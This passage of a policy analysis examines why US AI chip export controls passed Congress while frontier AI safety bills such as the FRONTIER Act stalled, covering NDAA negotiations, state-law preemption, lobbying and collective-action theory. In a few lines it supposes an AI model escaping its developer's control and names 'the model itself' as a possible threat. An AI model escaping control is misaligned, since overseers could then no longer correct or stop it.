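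Each chamber of Congress normally prepares its own version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and then a small group of leaders and committee chairs negotiates a final text in private. Both chambers vote on that text as a whole. The negotiators can therefore drop a popular provision without a recorded vote, and a committee chair can usually keep out provisions on subjects the committee is responsible for.

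The fiscal 2027 bill faced opposition in both chambers. The House Armed Services Committee approved it 44–12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed it on July 22. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219–206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216–212. On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked a motion to begin debate, which needed 60 votes and failed 50–46. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's draft.

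The Nvidia scandal then helped the chip bills. Lau and colleagues report that the bills gained momentum because Trump got Jensen Huang reinstated, and that Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final text. The bills' last hurdle was approval from Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on December 4 that Scott had given it the day before, shortly before he opened the hearing at which senators questioned Huang.

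The leaders approved three measures:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. It would also restrict Chinese AI firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, which BIS began to do by rule in November.
- The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, to prevent diversion to China.
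- The MATCH Act (S. 4281 and H.R. 8170) would further restrict the chipmaking tools that foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to China. US officials would negotiate with allied governments first and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier version barred those companies from servicing some machines already in China. They would now need US permission instead.

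Accounts differ on how long the OVERWATCH ban would last. Eastland writes that it would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised bill as a permanent ban. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said the January version would hold back Blackwells for at least two years. Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4. Neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues describe a ban on the H200, the chip that started the argument, so Trump could probably keep licensing it.

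The January version also gave Congress 30 days to review a license and block it by joint resolution, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*. A president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Mast compared his bill to the rules for foreign sales of military equipment. Under those rules, Congress passed three resolutions in 2019 to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. A flat ban on Blackwell chips would constrain a president far more than a right of review.

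None of the three measures was law on December 4, since neither chamber had voted on the final NDAA, but their chances were good. Eastland notes that the NDAA has passed every year for half a century, and the measures had already survived the private negotiations in which the GAIN AI Act was dropped.

### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Congress's most lopsided vote on AI rules came on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The vote protected the states' power to regulate but created no federal rule. Supporters of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, then tried to add it to the fiscal 2026 defense bill, the NDAA. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The NDAA passed without preemption or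 the GAIN AI Act because even a must-pass bill includes only what its negotiators accept.

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, he set up the Justice Department task force on state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". Democrats, some of his MAGA supporters and the attorneys general of 22 states opposed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

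Jay Obernolte of California, the leading House Republican on AI, wanted preemption as part of a broader law. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that he spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She agreed partly because of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

On June 4, two days after Trump signed his voluntary testing order, the two released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people used AI. Large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and let licensed auditors check them every six months. The draft would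 also have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is more than six times the center's current operating budget.

The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It covers any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

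| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual compliance audit |
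| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessment of its risk controls |

Companies that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The outside body in the top tier would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

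The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

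No American official clearly has that power now, as the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic showed. LawAI argues that officials used legally doubtful powers without giving the company due process, and that Congress should fix this problem as soon as possible. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would give officials a new power and limit their ability to improvise, which might appeal to both developers and safety advocates.

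### How preemption divided the supporters of safety rules

Chip bills don't raise this dispute, because export licensing is a federal job and no state has its own list of chips that companies may not send to China. A member voting on the OVERWATCH Act can consider China, Nvidia and the President without worrying that the bill will override a law in their home state.

States moved first on AI safety. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its head, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting definitions and duties would be especially costly for smaller companies, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors made much the same argument. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight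 of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Democratic cosponsor Scott Peters praises uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

This led groups that wanted federal safety rules to oppose a bill that contained them. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a federal minimum into a maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's state before the draft was released. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it over preemption, as did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two software and technology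 trade groups supported the draft.

The July bill was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. But those are the subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the clause is aimed at those laws, according to Trahan's summary. The bill would leave little of value to a state legislator who wanted strict safety rules.

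There may be room for a deal. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose safety bill the White House opposed, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep their authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He objects partly to the length of the freeze in the June draft, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

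On November 19, Trahan proposed to replace the clause with "floor preemption", under which state laws would still apply if they protected people more than the federal law did. This would address Carson's complaint but not provide most of what Schruers wants, because companies could still face different rules in different states. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

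Preemption explains the bill's trouble in 2026 well, but it explains less about the years before. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a federal licensing body for advanced AI in September 2023, when the states had no frontier safety laws to displace. Congress didn't pass that either, so something else was already holding safety legislation back before the preemption fight made it harder to pass.

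### Committees, vehicles and vetoes

Part of the trouble was procedural. The June draft covered safety, research funding, cybersecurity, schools and jobs, and as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. The eleven bills that cleared the House Science Committee in July carried most of the package, but Saxena notes that the FRONTIER Act was not among them. The House sent that bill to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill in November.

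The OVERWATCH Act had an easier path because its author chaired the House committee responsible for export controls, and the chair of the corresponding Senate committee eventually supported it. But committee support alone didn't get it enacted. After a 42–2 committee vote in January, the bill waited more than ten months until leaders agreed to attach it to the defense bill.

AI safety rules could in principle also pass as part of the NDAA. The House version of the fiscal 2027 bill already contains a program for reporting AI incidents, though only for Defense Department systems. Adding the FRONTIER Act would have required the leaders of more committees to agree, and they would first have had to settle whether it should preempt state laws. The three chip bills, which did not raise that issue, were much easier to add at the last minute.

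To block the chip provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the President would have to veto the whole defense bill over restrictions on China that both parties' leaders support. Congress still needs either his signature or enough votes to override a veto. In December 2020, Trump vetoed the NDAA, partly because it left in place a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits, and both chambers overrode him.

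Vetoing the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill would do the president much less political harm. With floor preemption, the bill would leave in place the stricter state laws that his administration has spent a year trying to remove, which would also give him a ready reason to veto it.

Congress can pass domestic AI laws when the President wants them. On December 3, Trump signed a bipartisan overhaul of federal permitting that requires new data centers to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The administration expects the law to speed up data center construction. Its passage shows that general gridlock isn't the whole problem, though it is a poor guide to what would happen to a bill that could slow the release of models.

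### What the November election changed

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, which removes one point at which Republicans could block AI safety bills. In September, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Their leader, Jeffries, is about to replace Johnson as Speaker.

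The new majority has many proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill by Ted Lieu that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards enforced by fines.

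Divided government still blocks most of this. Under current Senate rules, Democrats need at least four Republican votes to end debate on an ordinary bill. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and, if every House member voted, up to 31 in the House. The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties, but unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

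Democrats also disagree among themselves over which committees should handle AI. Jeffries said in October that he might create a select panel on AI, but in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost his challenge to Schumer for Democratic leader on December 1. Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

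Investigations are easier than legislation because they don't need the President's signature. Schumer has promised inquiries into Nvidia and the administration's handling of chip sales, and Democrats have signaled that they will also examine what AI companies disclose about safety incidents. Subpoenas could bring out information that developers now keep private, but they can't force developers to run a test or delay a release.

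People close to the preemption debate don't expect a quick result. At a conference on December 1, Fiefia said he was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect a president to sign one within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Democrats will control the committees that write the next defense bill and could try to attach a narrower safety measure to it.

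## Who paid, who gained, and did lobbying decide the outcome?

The chip controls have cost a few companies, above all Nvidia, billions of dollars in sales. The political science theory of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits predicts that a few firms with a lot to lose will usually be the hardest opponents to beat. This contradicts a common explanation that uses the theory's terms, which is that the controls succeeded because the costs fell on so few firms while everyone else gained a little security.

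### Why small groups organize

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why some groups fight for their interests and others don't. He argued that self-interested people in a large group won't work together to get a law, even if they would all gain from it.

Suppose a law would be worth $10 to each of a million people, and the campaign to pass it would cost $1 million. Together they would gain $10 million, so the campaign is well worth paying for. But one person's contribution hardly changes the law's chances, and if it passes, she gets the $10 whether or not she contributed. So each person leaves it to the others, and the campaign never starts.

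A small group can avoid this problem if one member has enough at stake. That member will pay for the whole campaign if its own share of the group's gain is greater than the campaign's cost. Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged". His extreme case is a "group of one", a single large firm with a political interest of its own, where no other member could pay instead. Nvidia is close to being a group of one on chip exports, since AMD, its nearest American rival, has much less at stake.

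OpenStax's textbook chapter *Special Interest Politics* gives the example of a pollution rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and is worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The benefits total $3.4 billion and the costs $80 million, but the companies will probably lobby much harder than the public.

The sociologist Pamela Oliver objects in *Paradox of Group Size* that larger groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute. A few committed donors could pay for a campaign that benefits everyone. Olson himself thought that single industries often win tariffs and tax loopholes but have less power over questions that divide the whole country, because they then face other organized groups. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop measures it opposed.

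### Where the two kinds of rule belong

Olson's account mostly explains who organizes. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used how a policy's costs and benefits are both distributed to predict the kind of politics it produces. He set out the idea in *Political Organizations* (1973) and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) reviews the later book and gives Wilson's names for the four types of politics. The examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

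| Costs | Benefits | Type of politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group | Telecommunications rules |
| Concentrated | Spread widely | Entrepreneurial | Closing a tax loophole |
| Spread widely | Concentrated | Client | Spending on rivers and harbors |
| Spread widely | Spread widely | Majoritarian | Increases in welfare |

Chip controls and frontier AI safety rules both look like entrepreneurial politics. Both put costs on a few firms and are meant to protect the public, chip controls from a stronger Chinese military and safety rules from an AI catastrophe.

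Such policies don't always fail. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, quotes Wilson's view that major new policies often follow "dramatic or critical events" or "extraordinary leadership". Politicians can win attention by attacking an "evil", especially one they can link to a particular company. In the 1960s, Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organized businesses. But until someone makes that attack, the firms have the advantage. Wilson's theory therefore predicts that both export controls and AI safety rules would struggle, and doesn't explain why only export controls became binding.

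The costs to companies make the outcome harder to explain. BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year, which at $200 an hour would have cost AI developers a total of $1 million a year. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge on the H20 in a single quarter because of the chip controls. If costs had decided the outcome, the reporting rule should have survived and the chip controls should have been at serious risk.

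Gustavsson criticizes Wilson for not saying what costs and benefits are measured against. For chip controls, the choice of baseline changes the prediction. Compared with free trade, a control imposes a concentrated cost. Once the control exists, lifting it gives Nvidia a large benefit and spreads the risk thinly over everyone else, which Wilson calls client politics. He expected the beneficiaries to keep a low profile so that nobody would organize against them. His table therefore explains the loosening of the controls in 2025 better than their adoption.

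The theory could still be rescued if the chip controls had some advantage that it leaves out.

### Did the controls have organized winners?

Two groups stood to gain from the controls. American AI developers face weaker competition when Chinese rivals lack chips, and cloud companies can buy more chips when Chinese customers can't. If these companies gained a lot, there were concentrated interests on both sides, and Nvidia's resistance is less of a problem for the theory.

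By 2025, Anthropic publicly supported strict chip controls. CCE Online News reports that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips, because they wanted a secure supply. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American AI hardware.

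But none of this can explain the first rule. BIS issued it in October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI developers were still small companies, and the rush to buy chips had not begun. Accounts of the rule's origins describe officials and researchers pressing for it and companies protesting afterward.

Those who gained may do more to explain why the controls lasted. *Virtuous Capture* (Wansley 2019) argues that when powerful interests block a justified regulation, its supporters can do best by first passing laws that strengthen groups who will profit from it later. Nobody seems to have planned the chip controls for this purpose, but they may have had a similar effect. As chips became scarce, cloud companies gained a reason to want Chinese buyers served last.

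Even then, their support was not decisive. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act although two of the world's largest companies reportedly wanted it. The industry was also dividing. By autumn 2025, according to Phenomenal World, technology executives were more interested in selling American hardware around the world than in keeping it from China. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, accepted that the most advanced chips should be controlled, then turned to the opportunity abroad.

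### The officials who wanted the controls

Wilson's theory gives a large role to people who push policies through on behalf of an unorganized public. Several such people inside the government pushed for the chip controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reconstructs their work from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

The idea developed at two institutions. Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and security. In 2021 the commission recommended export controls on China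 in a 750-page report.

They also had a legal tool that officials had recently tried, the foreign direct product rule. The first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but the results were disappointing because suppliers argued that goods made abroad were not American exports. In 2020 the administration used the rule to reach those goods. McGuire told The Wire China that his group saw both a "chokepoint" in the supply chain and proof that the government could use it.

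All five men had joined the Biden administration by 2021. They had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition, and they later added AI chips to the plan. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. Chhabra, whom several former officials describe as a key architect, brought together the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments.

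Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow. That August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official said the exercises created an "enabling environment" and made the work more urgent. Later that month, the administration privately told Nvidia it needed licenses for its A100 and H100 chips. BIS published the full rule in October without waiting for the allies.

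Unlike the entrepreneurs Wilson described, who win by attracting publicity, Chhabra and his colleagues prepared the rule mostly in private and surprised the company it hurt most. They could do that because BIS already had the legal power to issue it and didn't need Congress or a public campaign.

Later events also fit this explanation. In 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800. The three other departments and the White House refused. After Trump returned to office, he fired the National Security Council's senior director for technology, David Feith, and the administration closed Feith's directorate. BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licenses. Jensen Huang could then argue Nvidia's case directly to the President, and the controls loosened.

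Many of The Wire China's sources helped design the controls and may overstate how much depended on them. They also disagree about what the controls were for. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, says in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that AI will drive future military operations. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, calls the military purpose "a nice lie" and thinks the real aim was economic competition. If Ball is right, the controls helped American companies more than their designers admitted, but that wouldn't mean the companies had asked for them.

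A bigger problem is that AI safety had capable officials too. Buchanan later became Biden's special adviser on AI and helped shape the executive order of October 2023. That order produced one short-lived reporting requirement, while the chip project he had worked on produced a lasting system of controls. Committed officials were probably necessary for the chip controls, but officials got much further where the law already gave them power.

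### How much did Nvidia lose?

Strong demand elsewhere could have made the controls easier for Nvidia to bear. The controls limited its business in China, but its accounts show that sales there, including Hong Kong, still grew from about $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13% over the same period because sales to other countries grew even faster.

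The H20 decision in April 2025 did more damage. Nvidia first warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, but recorded only $4.5 billion for the quarter that ended that month because it could reuse some of the materials. It said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Nvidia could absorb these losses more easily than most companies could, because its total revenue for the April quarter was about $44 billion.

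A chip shortage also reduces how much an export control costs the chipmaker. If Nvidia can't make enough H200s for everyone, it can sell a chip it had meant for China to an American customer and lose little. This was harder with the H20, because Nvidia had designed it for China and other customers could buy better chips.

Like the explanation about organized winners, this one has a timing problem, because BIS adopted the rule before the boom that made it affordable. In August 2022 Nvidia told investors that the new license requirement put about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales at risk. Nvidia was in a slump, and its revenue for the quarter fell to about $5.9 billion, from $7.1 billion a year earlier.

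Nvidia increased its lobbying against the controls even as its sales elsewhere grew. Strong demand probably helped the controls survive by limiting the damage to a company that many Americans own shares in.

The chipmaking equipment companies handled the controls differently from Nvidia. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired the firm of Bruce Mehlman, a well-known lobbyist, and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies. According to The Wire China, they cooperated enough to persuade many officials that narrowly targeted rules would work, and they kept doing a lot of business in China. Nvidia's representatives often dismissed their critics as stupid or uninformed. A former Commerce official recalled that the company "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have done better by arguing over where to draw it. In this period, lobbying seems to have affected the details of the controls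 more than whether they were imposed.

### What $5 million could buy

At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight his GAIN AI Act. But Legis1, a company that compiles lobbying data, puts Nvidia's in-house lobbying in 2025 at $3.46 million, including $1.9 million in the third quarter. Banks's figure may include outside firms. The disclosures cover everything Nvidia lobbied on, so it presumably spent less on this bill alone.

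Even $5 million is very little compared with what Nvidia stood to lose. Let *L* be the profit it would lose if the bill passed, and *p* the amount by which lobbying reduces the bill's chance of passing. The lobbying pays for itself if

*p* × *L* > $5 million.

Eastland reports that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, or $9.6 billion a year at that rate. If half of this is profit, Nvidia makes $4.8 billion a year from these sales. Lobbying against a bill that would wipe out one year of that profit would pay for itself if it cut the bill's chance of passing by only about 0.1 percentage points, say from 50% to 49.9%.

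That overstates what Nvidia's lobbyists achieved in fighting the GAIN AI Act, because the bill would have given American customers priority instead of banning all sales. Nvidia was also selling very little in China when it fought the bill. *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC* (Shanthi M, 2025) puts H20 sales at about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

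| Yearly China sales | Profit at an assumed 50% | Change needed if the bill removes all of it | Change needed if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.6 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| $200 million | $100 million | 5 percentage points | 50 percentage points |

The first row is closer to Nvidia's situation, because the company was defending the much larger business it hoped to have once Washington and Beijing allowed more sales. If we assume only the low sales of late 2025 and a mild bill, $5 million would have been a bad investment.

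So it made sense for Nvidia to spend the money even if its lobbyists had almost no effect. The spending shows how much the company had at stake but is poor evidence that it worked. To judge whether it worked, it is better to look at when Nvidia won and lost.

### Winning in 2025, losing in 2026

Nvidia's costs were concentrated throughout, so they can't explain why its results changed.

| Period | White House position | Result for Nvidia |
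|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | Wanted the controls | Lost repeatedly, as BIS restricted its best chips and then their replacements |
| Late 2025 | Opposed the GAIN AI Act and wanted H200 sales | Won in Congress and got approval to sell the H200 |
| Late 2026 | Supported keeping Blackwell chips from China | Lost ground, as BIS tightened its rules and leaders put three chip bills in the defense bill |

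The GAIN AI Act had bipartisan support. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales* lists Tom Cotton and Elizabeth Warren among its sponsors, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the defense bill. Nvidia argued that the act would restrict competition worldwide in industries that use ordinary computing chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met separately with Trump and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the act's removal from the defense bill as a "massive lobbying win".

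It was also a White House win. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that the White House opposed the bill too. Nvidia's lobbying and the White House's opposition are hard to separate as causes, partly because Huang had lobbied the President directly. Nvidia's record shows at most that its lobbying succeeded when the White House shared its position. It had no comparable success under Biden.

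Olson's point about national questions helps explain the reversal. In 2025 few voters had heard of the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators could drop it in private. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive was answering questions on television about smuggling and a suspected Chinese spy. The Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy* similarly argues that a scandal can give a large, unorganized public something to react to and create an opportunity for reform. The scandal can then take the place of some of the organizing that Olson thought a large group would fail to do.

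Huang's private access to politicians also became a liability. Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026) that Huang had found time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago but not for a public hearing that June. At the December hearing, Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies first, which was the purpose of the bill he had fought. Nvidia also announced that week that it would require foreign customers that rent out computing power to install software that can track its chips' location. An industry group that included Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly unworkable.

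The Nvidia scandal only partly explains why chip controls became binding. The AI OVERWATCH Act had cleared a House committee by a large margin nine months earlier. And although Trump helped Huang return as chief executive, he did not want to sell Blackwell chips to China anyway. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed the public about AI models, but the main federal response was a voluntary accord. Congress had chip bills with broad support when the Nvidia scandal broke, but it had no safety bill with similar support.

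### Money for and against safety rules

AI developers never formed a single bloc against regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal. In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. By 2026 OpenAI supported some mandatory federal rules.

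Anthropic has been more consistent. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025, opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, and now wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it.

Self-interest could explain some of the support. A large developer already publishes a safety framework, so a law requiring one costs it little and may burden smaller rivals more. A federal law that overrides state laws could save it money. DeLong mentions that the legal scholar Peter Schuck objected to Wilson's typology by asking what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. A developer can't tell in advance whether a safety agency would ask it for a report or delay its best model for months. Companies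 that expect a report can support a law that others will fight because they expect a delay.

Fear of stricter rules later may also explain why opponents committed so much money to fighting rules that cost little. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors a single national framework over separate state laws. It launched with more than $100 million in commitments, at least twenty times what Banks says Nvidia spent against his bill. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars more to its own committees, mainly for state races.

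Supporters of safety rules raised less. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, set up a rival network called Public First, which aimed to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy group, Public First Action, in February 2026. People connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers, were therefore funding opposite sides of the same election. Ordinary lobbying cost much less, and each company reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

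The election money came too late to explain why safety legislation first stalled. Congress ignored the proposal for a federal licensing body in 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed. SB 1047 offers the best evidence for industry influence in those early years. Newsom vetoed it after OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz objected. But his stated reason, that the bill singled out models by size, was reasonable, and some independent critics shared it.

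The money also did not reliably stop supporters of safety rules from winning. California enacted SB 53 a month after Leading the Future launched, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, still won his race for Congress. Campaign money can still have an effect that election results would barely show, if legislators avoid a subject because they fear becoming the next target.

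## Did it matter that chip controls had a named adversary?

Having China as a named adversary probably helped the chip controls, because officials could present them as protection against a military rival. It also hurt frontier AI safety rules, because opponents could argue that any rule on American developers would help China. But the United States loosened its chip controls in 2025 while still treating China as a rival, so the adversary can't be the whole explanation.

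### How an issue becomes a security threat

Political scientists use the word "securitization" for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory most fully in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, summarizes it, the process has four steps:

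1. A speaker with authority, usually a political leader, declares that something is a threat.
2. The speaker says whose survival it threatens, such as that of a state or a community.
3. The audience whose consent the speaker needs accepts the claim. Until then, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move".
4. The government takes emergency measures that normal politics would not allow.

The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, so an exaggerated danger can become a security issue while a serious one does not. An audience is more likely to accept a claim about a threat if the speaker holds a position of authority and the threat resembles ones the audience already fears.

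The first three steps were largely complete for Chinese access to chips before BIS wrote its first AI chip rule. Presidents since Nixon had encouraged trade with China in the hope that it would become more liberal. Phenomenal World traces the change to the first Trump administration's 2017 National Security Strategy, which treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. Congress soon acted on this view in its defense bill for fiscal 2019, which barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Zhang and Wang's *Studying the narrative of US policy towards China*, a text-mining study of China-related legislation in the three Congresses from 2017 to the start of 2023, found a surge in such legislation and a persistently negative view of China.

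Washington already saw China as a threat by October 2022, so BIS only had to connect advanced chips with that threat. It did this by arguing that the chips help China design weapons.

The fourth step fits less well. BIS used an ordinary licensing law, with exemptions much older than the dispute over AI chips, and no leader first made the case in a dramatic speech. The chip controls owe a lot to gradual change and bureaucratic routine, which McDonald criticizes the theory for neglecting because it concentrates on the words of leaders at one moment.

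Many people have also called AI models a threat, but they have not agreed on who or what the threat is. Harm from an American model could come from a careless developer, a criminal, a foreign spy or the model itself. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned a Senate subcommittee of "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two to three years. At a House roundtable described by Newsday, one member worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data and another about AI-generated pornography of real people.

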